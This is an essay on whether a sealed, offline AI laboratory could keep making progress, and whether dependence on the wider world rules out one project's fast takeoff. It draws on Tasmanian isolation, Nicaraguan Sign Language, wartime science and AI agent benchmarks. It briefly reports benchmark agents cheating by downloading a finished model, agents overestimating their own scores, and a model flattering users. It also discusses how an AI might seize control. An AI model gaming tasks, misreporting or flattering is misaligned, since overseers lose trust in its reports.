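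Most of that prehistoric time went into finding food, raising children and sleeping. If only one hour in a thousand led to new knowledge, the copies could match those hours in six months. Nobody knows the real fraction, and the copies might use their time better or worse than people did. The calculation is therefore inconclusive, but it does make the length of human history a weaker objection than it first appears.

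Tomasik accepts much of this. He says speed and ease of copying are perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks fast to human observers. In his view, an AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person might be worth 10,000 engineers, but there should be far more human AI developers than that by then. Enough copies of the AI could outnumber them too, he says.

Speed helps less when the copies have to wait for something to happen. Wheat takes months to grow, so copies that did a year of thinking per day would do a century or more of it before each harvest. Byrnes replies that good judgement reduces the need for new evidence. Some scientists have made far more lasting progress per measurement than others, and he says the necessary data is often already in published papers that people have analysed poorly. An AI with a blank start would have no papers to read, so that last point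 would not apply to it.

Evolution also gave people a head start. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 6 × 10^9 bits at two bits per letter. That is about 1/35 of the space talkie's parameters take up, so the genome can hold little encyclopedic knowledge. It could easily hold a good learning method, along with drives such as hunger and curiosity that steer what people learn. Tomasik notes that the brain also has specialised parts for things like fear and reward, and that it is unclear how many of these an AI would need.

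Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to develop all this, which suggests the method may be hard to find. That difficulty does not count against Byrnes's claim that such a method exists, and in the blank-start case the builders are allowed to supply it anyway.

Byrnes also doesn't expect anyone to keep the AI away from books. He thinks it would learn from people in a loose sense, as people learn from each other. If asked about a subject it knew nothing about, it might spend a day reading everything on it. He argues from human history that an AI could manage without books, but the AI he forecasts would have them.

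### Starting from human knowledge and going beyond it

An AI that starts from human knowledge can still go beyond it. AlphaGo Master, another version of the Go program, first learned from human games and used some features designed by people. It then improved by playing against itself, and in January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days and 29 million games of training, beat Master by 89 games to 11, so starting from human knowledge may have held Master back a little.

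Language models might go beyond their training text in the same way, at least where something can check their work, and mathematics is the best place to look for this. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. If OpenAI trained this model like its others, the model started from an enormous amount of human writing, but a new theorem is by definition not in that writing.

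Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI says the results without a formal proof could contain errors, and outside mathematicians have probably barely begun to check them.

The Lean proofs, if they hold up, fit Byrnes's account fairly well, because Lean can check a proof automatically, just as the rules of chess determine who won a game. The other manuscripts are a harder test of his account. If most of them are also correct, the model can probably tell good mathematics from bad without a program to check it.

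## What happens to people who are cut off from others' knowledge?

Rising seas have cut off whole societies, deaf children have grown up without a language, and wars have stopped journals from reaching scientists. These cases are the closest we have to an experiment on the offline case, although the isolated groups usually differed from everyone else in other ways.

### Regions that the sea cut off

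Around 10,000 BC the ice sheets melted, and the sea flooded the land that had joined Asia to America and Tasmania to mainland Australia. For more than 11,000 years, almost no technology passed between the separated regions. The economist Michael Kremer treats this separation as a natural experiment in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), because an accident divided the groups much as an experimenter might have.

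Kremer assumes that a person is as likely to invent something in a large population as in a small one. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology should improve in proportion to the number of people:

growth rate of technology = g × population

Here g is the research productivity of one person. For most of history, better technology mainly meant that the same land could feed more people, who then invented more. Regions with more land should therefore have started with more people and drawn further and further ahead. They did finish in that order:

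| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Technology around 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | Printing, firearms and ocean-going ships |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | Hunting and gathering, without either |
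| Flinders Island | 0.00068 | 0 | None, because the inhabitants had died out |

If population made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be one in 24. Adding Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, lowers the chance to one in 120. Its inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off, and nobody knows why.

Five regions are a very small sample, and they differed in more than size. Jared Diamond later argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Eurasia also had many more wild plants and animals suitable for farming. Kremer's equation doesn't fit the densities especially well either. When he adjusts it to match the Old World, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. He can raise the prediction to about 0.2 by assuming a larger starting population and treating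 sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because population and technology each increase the other. Collins raises this difficulty with interpreting Kremer's paper in *More people, more ideas*. Comparing regions by land area partly avoids the problem, since the sea determined how much land each region had.

In Kremer's basic equation, a small population improves its technology slowly but never loses any. He notes that Tasmania seems to have lost some, since people there once made bone tools and later stopped.

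### How a small society might lose skills

Tasmania's isolation is the longest known in human history, according to Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the isolation itself caused the Tasmanians to lose skills. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from about 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from about 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years. Fish bones also disappeared from the island's sites about 3,800 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of item in their toolkit, while people on the Australian mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

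Henrich's explanation is that people copy one another imperfectly. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most end up worse than that person, but a few do better, through luck or an experiment that works. The average skill in the group, z, then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm. α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. β measures how much the copies vary. Variation helps because the next generation copies only the best result, and a larger group is more likely to contain a very good one. The 0.577 is a mathematical constant.

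The skill improves when Δz is above zero, which requires

N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

Suppose that β is 1 for two skills, and that α is 6 for the easier one and 8 for the harder one:

| Skill | Smallest group that keeps it | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (α = 6) | About 230 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| Harder (α = 8) | About 1,700 | +0.9 | −0.7 |

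When the group shrinks from 4,000 to 800, the easier skill keeps improving, but more slowly, while the harder one starts to decay. This would explain why Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. It would also explain why lost skills did not return. Someone might reinvent a good fishing spear, but if the group is too small, the people who copy it will gradually lose the skill again.

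The figure of 800 learners is Henrich's own estimate for Tasmania. He starts from 4,000 people at the time of European contact, counts only one sex because men and women did different work, and leaves out children and older people. The values of α and β in the example are invented because nobody has measured them for real tools. This is a serious weakness, since a suitable choice of α could explain almost any loss. The population is also uncertain, with colonists' estimates ranging from 2,000 to 20,000. The highest estimate would give 4,000 learners, enough to keep even the harder skill in the example.

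Other researchers have suggested that Tasmanians gave up these tools because they didn't need them in their climate. Henrich responds by comparing the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who hunted similar animals in a colder climate. The Fuegians had bows, several kinds of barbed spear, nets, sewn canoes and fitted clothing. They also had regular contact with larger groups to the north. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, the Tasmanians and the Tiwi tied for the simplest tools for getting food. The Tiwi were some 5,500 people living on two tropical islands, and they had little contact with mainland Australia.

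### The dispute over Tasmania

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that the Tasmanians' technology may have been adequate for the life they led. He also criticised the assumption that everyone copies the best performer. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues criticised both the model and the evidence in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016).

They argue that the loss was much smaller than Henrich's account implies. Bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. Long after giving up bone points, Tasmanians were still making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, all of which are harder to make. If the population had become too small to keep difficult skills, it should have stopped making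 canoes before it stopped making bone points.

The fishing evidence is also in doubt. Henrich mentions a suggestion that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. He replies that Tasmanians would then never have fished, which is just as puzzling for people living on a cool coast. But if they never fished, their lack of fishing is not evidence that isolation destroys skills.

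Vaesen and colleagues cite studies of small societies in which children learn mostly from their parents. In the model, the link between population and skill disappears if people learn only from their parents or copy whatever most others do. They also point out that people can practise more, so a community that loses its best net-maker doesn't have to accept worse nets.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If people copy the best performer in a fraction p of cases and their parents in the rest, the formula becomes

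Δz = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

A small p slows everything down, but a group still needs the same number of learners to avoid losing the skill. Group size stops mattering only when p is exactly zero. That seems a good answer, because people everywhere sometimes learn from others more skilled than their parents. The Aka foragers of central Africa, for instance, learn from great hunters. The shape of the skill distribution doesn't seem crucial either. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012), who later became one of the model's main critics, replaced Henrich's unusual distribution with an ordinary bell curve and got much the same result, with a somewhat lower risk of loss.

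Comparisons between living or recent societies support Henrich less. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools, one in 10 groups of fishers and farmers in Oceania and the other in 45 food-producing societies from several continents. The other six found no link, and four of those found that only the riskiness of the environment mattered.

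Henrich and colleagues object that several of the negative studies counted the wrong people. In the model, N is the number of people who share knowledge, including neighbours, so a census of one group may miss most of them. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers rarely know who learned from whom. Henrich and colleagues leave the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and say that little in the theory depends on that one case.

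In *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), Vaesen and colleagues say they never denied that population size can matter. They objected to archaeologists using it to explain the archaeological record. In 2023, *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* still called the hypothesis "highly debated".

### Paper planes

Laboratory experiments can control group size. In several, people with access to more examples did better at tasks such as tying knots or designing virtual fishing nets. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite with paper planes.

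In one experiment, 543 students built planes in chains of eight generations. Each student studied the planes of one, two or four people from the previous generation and then built one. In chains where students saw one example, planes flew 1.21 metres further by the end. With two examples the gain was 0.22 metres, and with four the distance fell by 0.23 metres. Students who worked alone, building eight planes each, improved by 1.38 metres.

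The larger groups did produce better planes to copy at the start, as Henrich's model assumes. But the students had to look at every plane, including the bad ones, and they copied less accurately when there were more planes. Fay and colleagues suspect that the extra planes overloaded the students' memory. In the experiments where larger groups did better, participants could see the scores and go straight to the best example. More people probably help only if learners can find the best work and ignore the rest.

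### Children who made a language

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Nicaragua. Until the 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans lived apart from one another, in hearing families that didn't know a sign language. Deaf people communicated with gestures of their own, which linguists call home signs. A special school in Managua began taking deaf children in 1977, about 50 at first. By 1983 it and a nearby vocational school together had more than 400 deaf pupils.

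The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish and lip-reading, with little success. But in the playground and on the buses, the children combined their gestures into a shared system. Younger children learned it from the older ones and made it more regular. Within a few cohorts it had become a full language, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language.

Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek tested part of this process in *Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (2004). They showed a cartoon to 30 deaf signers, ten from each of three successive groups of pupils, and asked them to describe it. In one scene, a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a steep street. Nicaraguans who could hear, gesturing as they spoke, showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, and the oldest signers mostly did the same. Younger signers usually made one sign for rolling and another for going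 down. Separate signs look less like the event, but signers can recombine them to describe new events, as English speakers do with words. The older signers seldom separated the two themselves, so they had not taught the children to do it.

So people can create something as complex as a language in a decade or two, with no one to teach them. This supports Steven Byrnes's point that humanity invented its knowledge without outside help. But the children could see the gestures of the hearing people around them, and humans very likely have an evolved talent for language. A language also doesn't have to match facts about the outside world the way a theory of gravity does, since any sign for "cat" will work if everyone uses it.

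The children also needed one another. Deaf adults in Nicaragua who never joined the signing community still have only home signs after decades of use. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues tested four of them in *Number without a language model* (2011). All four had jobs and handled money, but they could not reliably match the exact number of objects in sets of more than three. They had not worked out counting on their own, although they lived among people who counted every day.

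Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, tested whether signers could predict what a person with a mistaken belief would do. Adults from the first group of pupils did worse than signers about ten years younger, whose language had more signs for thinking and knowing. Two years later, the older group had learned more of these signs and did better on the test. The study had fewer than 20 participants, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that people can miss a fairly basic idea until others give them the words for it.

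### Scientists without foreign journals

Unlike the home signers, an isolated AI laboratory would have a library, so a closer comparison is a trained researcher who loses contact with the field. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan learned much of his mathematics in southern India from a single book, an out-of-date English collection of some 5,000 results. He then worked mostly alone until he wrote to G. H. Hardy at Cambridge in 1913. Hardy later estimated that about two thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India was rediscovery. The rest was enough to make him famous, but he had spent much of his time on problems that others had already solved.

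The First World War isolated scientists on a much larger scale. From 1914, enemy countries' journals arrived late or not at all. After the war, Allied scientists kept Germans and Austrians out of international conferences and organisations, and the boycott did not formally end until 1926. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger measured the damage in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018).

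To separate the loss of foreign research from the war's other effects on science, they used citations to measure how much scientists in each country and field had relied on the best recent research from abroad rather than from home. They defined the best research as the small percentage of papers that other scientists cited most. They could then compare scientists who had relied more on foreign research with those who had relied more on research from home, since both groups lived through the war but only the first lost its main source of new ideas.

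After 1914, scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in leading journals than other scientists. They also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1 percent of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent. The most productive scientists had the largest decline in absolute terms.

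This comparison is probably the best evidence on the offline case that involves people. The scientists kept their training, their laboratories and every book already in the library, but losing just the flow of new work from one part of the world made them less productive. However, fields that relied on foreign work may have suffered more from the war for some other reason, such as losing more young researchers to the army.

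The First World War did not stop Einstein from completing general relativity in Berlin in November 1915, but he still had colleagues in Germany and correspondents in neutral countries. British astronomers learned of the theory through Willem de Sitter in the Netherlands.

### Losing a search engine, gaining an encyclopedia

More recent studies look at smaller changes in access. In March 2010 Google closed its search engine for mainland China, which made foreign material harder to find there, though much of it was still online. Dongmin Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, compared Chinese companies whose inventions drew heavily on foreign technology with those that relied on it less. Innovation quality fell in the first group relative to the second. As in the war, those who had relied most on outside knowledge lost the most. Other changes that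 affected the same companies at about the same time could also have contributed to the result.

Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley avoided that problem with a randomised trial (*Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, 2018). They had graduate students write several dozen articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover, then published a random half of them. Later journal papers were closer in wording to the published articles than to the unpublished ones.

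Similar wording does not prove that the chemistry improved. Still, the students took everything in the articles from existing publications. Scientists evidently don't use all the knowledge they could get, and a clear summary in an obvious place changes how they use it. A sealed laboratory could therefore get more out of its stored library by organising it better, which is mildly encouraging.

### What carries over to AI copies

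Henrich wrote about people, so applying his formula to AI is an inference, but it suggests that an isolated group of AI copies would be unlikely to lose skills as he thinks the Tasmanians did. A person needs years to learn a craft from someone else and usually ends up worse at it, whereas one copy of an AI can pass on to the others exactly what it learned in further training. In the formula, this makes α close to zero, and the average skill never falls. A laboratory can also keep backups, while Tasmanian knowledge existed only in people's memories.

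Copying is less exact when one model learns from another's output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. The rarer material disappeared first, and then quality declined, which looks much like Henrich's account of Tasmania. A laboratory could avoid most of this by keeping its original text and mixing it into each new model's training data.

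Exact copying also has a drawback, because improvements in Henrich's model come from the few learners who happen to do better than the person they copied. He notes that when copying is perfect, α and β are both zero, and the formula then gives no progress, however large the group is. A million copies of one AI might make similar guesses and similar mistakes. Even separately developed models have this problem to some extent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

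Developers can add variety on purpose. DeepMind added random noise to AlphaGo Zero's choice of moves so that it would try some it would otherwise have ignored. Copies could also work on different problems or receive different training. But variety is useful only if something can pick out the good results, as the paper planes showed. Most subjects have no automatic check like those for proofs and code.

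The two models also differ in how much a larger population speeds up progress. In Kremer's, a million researchers make progress a thousand times as fast as a thousand researchers do. In Henrich's, with α at zero and the same β, they improve a skill only about 1.9 times as fast, because the gain depends on the logarithm of N. Kremer's equation covers a whole society's technology and Henrich's covers a single skill, so neither ratio applies directly to an AI project. But anyone who expects a million copies of an AI to do the work of a million independent scientists is assuming something much closer to Kremer's model, and also that the copies would think differently enough from one another to be independent.

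## Could an AI laboratory keep making progress offline today?

A leading AI laboratory that lost its internet connection today would probably keep improving its models, but it would fall behind laboratories that stayed online. Most of the written knowledge it needs would fit on drives in a desk drawer. It would have more trouble replacing the new ideas it gets from other people, and it could no longer test its models on people and problems it hadn't chosen.

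Suppose the laboratory keeps its staff, chips, power and food supply. Before going offline, it copies whatever papers, software and models it wants. After that, no information comes in or goes out. This is a mild version of the offline case because it ignores the need to replace worn-out chips.

### How big the stored copy would be

| What the laboratory copies | Approximate size in terabytes |
|---|---|
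| English Wikipedia, about 7 million articles, compressed and without pictures | 0.025 |
| arXiv, an online archive of about 3 million scientific papers, at 3 megabytes each | 9 |
| The Stack v2, a collection of public source code without near-duplicates | 32 |
| FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text | 44 |
| Twenty large AI models that anyone can download, at 1 terabyte each | 20 |
| Total | 105 |

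Four 30-terabyte hard drives would hold all of this. The web text alone is more than 50 times what talkie learned from.

The copy would lack most books, many journals, the internal manuals of companies such as Nvidia, and anything that nobody has written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded from written sources alone, and that all the successful ones had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. The sealed AI laboratory would keep its own experts, but it could no longer hire people with know-how from elsewhere.

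The copy would also start to go out of date immediately. Researchers add more than 20,000 papers a month to arXiv, so after a year the laboratory would be missing at least 240,000.

### What would stop arriving

Nobody has measured how soon a laboratory would miss each flow from outside, so the times below are rough guesses.

| Flow | When the laboratory would miss it | What it could use instead |
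|---|---|---|
| User feedback | With its first new model | Staff, and records of earlier conversations |
| Outside labelling | Within months | Staff, automatic checks and other AI models |
| Other groups' ideas | After about half a year | Its own research |
| Fresh data | At once for news, much later for mathematics or programming | Stored text, simulations and its own experiments |
| Software fixes | After a year or more | Its own programmers |

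Software is probably the smallest problem. Old programs keep working on old chips, and a sealed network needs few security updates. The staff could fix bugs in open-source software such as PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, but they would have to work around bugs in Nvidia's closed libraries.

User feedback matters more. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after its own tests had mostly looked good. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. User feedback was also part of the cause, because OpenAI had started to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. A sealed laboratory would avoid that mistake, but it might take much longer to notice others.

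AI agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves, already have a similar problem with their own work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agents could test their work on example cases, and the researchers then graded it on hidden ones. On a scale where 100 is roughly the best result anyone could expect, the work scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the examples. The agents overestimated their scores on the hidden cases by an average of 21 points.

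In one task, the agents had to find a way of detecting damaged bearings from their vibrations. Every attempt scored perfectly on the machines in the examples, but the average score on new machines was about 33. On two other tasks, agents that got an extra hour and instructions to test each change on the examples did no better than agents that got only the extra hour. A sealed laboratory could hide some of its stored cases from its agents, but it couldn't record vibrations from a new kind of machine.

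In 2022, OpenAI described using about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Strong models now need harder exercises, which specialists have to write. The OWE-Bench tasks come from Mercor, a company that recruits such specialists, and cover subjects including earthquakes, aircraft and concrete buildings. About 400 tasks passed the automatic checks, and Mercor kept 26. It rejected any task on which a leading agent already got two thirds of the way to the best expected result. An AI laboratory is unlikely to employ many seismologists, so offline it would probably run out of good new exercises in subjects like seismology.

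### How quickly ideas spread between laboratories

Even rich laboratories rely heavily on other people's published work. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a transformer with an improved attention mechanism, both of which came from Google. The method for representing each token's position in the text came from a Chinese company, one of the methods for learning from human preferences came from Stanford, and most of the vocabulary came from OpenAI. Meta contributed a great deal of engineering, but the model would have been much harder to build without these parts.

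The most secretive laboratories publish little about their latest models. This makes it harder to tell how much they borrow, though they can still read what everyone else publishes.

The gap between open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed ones is a rough sign of how fast methods spread. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap grows to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed one.

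Other estimates of the lag vary with subject and method. In yaroslavvb (2026), *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the open model GLM-5.2 matches a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven months for understanding photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show.

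These figures don't directly measure how methods spread. Developers of open models may have fewer chips, which would make them slower even if they knew every method. They can also train on the answers of closed models, which lets them copy an ability without learning how the original developer produced it. Sometimes they find the method themselves. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining the training method. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open model of this kind, followed four months later. Open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published its method.

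It is still reasonable to guess that a leading laboratory could work offline for four to seven months without missing much, because at first it would already know many of the things discovered outside.

After that, its disadvantage would grow. Suppose that five laboratories contribute equally to better training methods, and that together they make training 2.8 times as efficient each year, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. A laboratory that had only its own fifth of the ideas would improve by

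2.8^(1/5) ≈ 1.23 times a year

After one year it would need 2.3 times as much compute as the others to get the same result, and after three years about 12 times as much.

The equal shares are invented, so the real loss could be smaller or larger. Different laboratories often make the same discovery, so a laboratory cut off from the other four would lose less than four fifths of the ideas. But universities and small companies contribute too, which makes one laboratory's share smaller and its loss larger. In either case, the sealed laboratory would still improve, much as scientists cut off by the First World War kept publishing, though less than before.

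### Secret projects were not sealed

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept its results secret but continued to draw on knowledge, people and materials from outside. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published their evidence for nuclear fission in January 1939, and physicists published roughly a hundred papers on it within a year. British scientists later brought their own secret calculations to the project. DuPont built its plutonium reactors, the US Treasury lent it more than 14,000 tons of silver for electrical equipment, and much of its uranium came from the Belgian Congo. At its peak, the project employed about 125,000 people. It is good evidence that a government can hide a large effort, but very weak evidence of what a group could do with no outside help.

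A small secret group can also get ahead of everyone else. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a way to send coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published essentially the same method, now called RSA, in 1977. They did not know about Cocks's work, which stayed secret until 1997. Cocks, however, could still draw on outside research, since he was free to read published mathematics.

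In this case, two groups reached the same idea independently within four years, which is mildly encouraging for a sealed laboratory. It would probably rediscover some of what it missed, as Ramanujan did in India, though four years is a long delay in AI.

### AI agents with and without the web

OWE-Bench also includes one of the few direct tests of whether AI agents need the web for technical work. Cole and colleagues had five models attempt all 26 tasks, eight times with web search and eight times without, for 2,080 runs in all. Six of the tasks were in machine learning, such as training a small language model to solve chess puzzles. Search made no measurable difference, raising the average score by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.018.

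This may be partly because agents used search in only 13 percent of the runs that offered it. So, on five of the tasks, the researchers told two of the models to study earlier work before writing any code. These agents searched in 79 of 80 runs, but did no better than agents with the same instructions and no web access.

When search did help, it mostly supplied small facts. One agent had already planned a faster program for an Nvidia chip, looked up the exact form of an instruction, and had the program working nine minutes later. Of 180 ideas from the web that ended up in finished work, 132 also appeared in the same model's offline runs. Cole and colleagues conclude that the hard part of these tasks is adapting known methods, not finding them. An older result in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with this. Agents of the time struggled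 to reproduce other people's improvements to a small language model's training, even when given written descriptions of them.

OWE-Bench gives only limited evidence that a sealed laboratory could keep making progress, because its agents with search saw only a stored copy of the web from 1 October 2026, which is what such a laboratory would have. The test therefore measures how much a stored library adds to what a recent model learned in training. It can't measure what the agents would lose by missing the next three years of research. The tasks were also short, and no agents, with or without search, could download software.

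In mathematics, an AI system proved some research-level results with only a small stored library. In *PACE*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked their system to prove 51 results from published papers, mostly about optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best solution to a problem. The system proved 20 of them. It could search the titles and summaries of earlier papers but not read the full texts, many of which a sealed laboratory would also have.

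Whether a task has a known solution may also affect how much the web helps. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a set of open scientific problems for AI agents, allows unrestricted internet access because looking things up is "essential to conduct research". That may be right for open problems even if search adds almost nothing on OWE-Bench. On training, *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that small search agents trained on the live web consistently beat those trained on stored or simulated pages. This matters little for a sealed laboratory, whose agents would have no live web to search.

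### Could agents supply the missing ideas?

If AI agents could do original research, a sealed laboratory could use them to try to replace the ideas it no longer received. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do such research, using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about controlling the personality a language model adopts, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables is given data unlike what it was built for.

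An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question, but not its methods or results. It had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional money for chips, and full web access. The original researchers then graded the agent's version as if reviewing it for the conference.

The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, needing only occasional human help with the set-up. But the researchers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

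The agents had sensible first ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

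The agents could ask a separate AI reviewer for comments, but it never recommended accepting either paper. The agents mostly responded to its criticism by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer that could reliably recognise good research would be very useful for training better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the rejections don't show whether this reviewer can recognise good research or might reject everything.

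Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went about as badly, so the result does not depend on one model, but developers have released stronger models since. The failures still matter for the offline case because lack of information did not cause them. The agents had access to the whole web but needed better judgement about which experiments were worth doing. In a sealed laboratory, the human staff would have to supply that judgement.

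Agents do better when the goal is a number they can measure. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent has ten hours and one chip to finish training a model that has only been through pretraining. In March 2026 the best agent scored 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the developers' own finished versions of the models. Some agents cheated, for example by downloading a finished model, which would at least be harder in a sealed laboratory.

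In later results from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a starting model trained by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5 percent, compared with 44.8 percent for the developer's version. The gap seems to be closing, although the March figures average several starting models and so are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored higher than the developer's at using other programs, by 93.5 to 84.0. Its largest shortfall was on open-ended user requests, where it scored 13.6 and the developer's version scored 49.2.

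## Does dependence on the rest of the world rule out a fast takeoff by one project?

A sealed laboratory would probably fall behind because it no longer received other people's ideas. Several writers think that the same kind of dependence would stop even a well-connected project from quickly leaving the world behind. In steps, their argument is:

1. AI progress so far has drawn on the work of a whole civilisation.
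2. To leave the rest of the world behind, a self-improving AI would have to replace that work with its own.
3. No single system could do so quickly.
4. So no single AI project will quickly leave the rest of the world behind.

Almost everyone agrees that AI progress has drawn on the work of a whole civilisation. Watson's builders used other people's encyclopedias and software, and training a language model requires a chip industry. People disagree about whether an AI would have to replace all of this, and how long that would take.

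### Hall: trading beats going it alone

The nanotechnologist J. Storrs Hall argues that an AI would do better to trade than to improve itself alone. In Tomasik's summary, an AI trying to become a world superpower would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, along with their machines and natural resources. It could get further by selling what it does best and buying the rest. Tomasik finds this one of the more convincing arguments against a sudden takeoff. He points out that power-hungry people usually go into finance, lobbying or technology, and seldom plan in isolation to take over the world.

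Hall also complains that many stories of an overnight takeoff are circular. The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015) quotes his remark that they "seem to assume hyperhuman capabilities at the starting point". The AI would already have to be superhuman to make the improvements that are supposed to make it superhuman.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, thinks that self-improvement has no ceiling, and his main evidence is science. Individual scientists get stuck in one way of thinking, but a community tries many, and eventually somebody finds one that fits the facts. A large enough group of human-level AIs could do the same and keep improving indefinitely. But they would first have to be as good as research scientists, and there would have to be a community of them, so Hall expects a slower takeoff than others had imagined.

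In 2007 that seemed to leave plenty of time. Hall thought one of the world's top ten supercomputers could run about one human-level mind, and that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. But programming was one of the first skilled jobs that language models did well, and developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. The copies may still work poorly as a scientific community, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

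Hall's argument about trade has held up better, but it is a stronger argument against a self-sufficient project than against a fast one. An AI company that buys its chips and sells its services can grow very fast. Trade does limit how far it can get ahead, since its suppliers can sell the same chips to its rivals. Tomasik also sees a danger in the strategy Hall recommends, because an AI that became popular software would have copies on computers everywhere and might then be able to seize control without improving itself.

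### Hanson: thousands of small insights

Robin Hanson, an economist who spent nine years as an AI researcher, debated Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson opens with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to improve a set of tools, use those to make even better ones, and keep the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He asks what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

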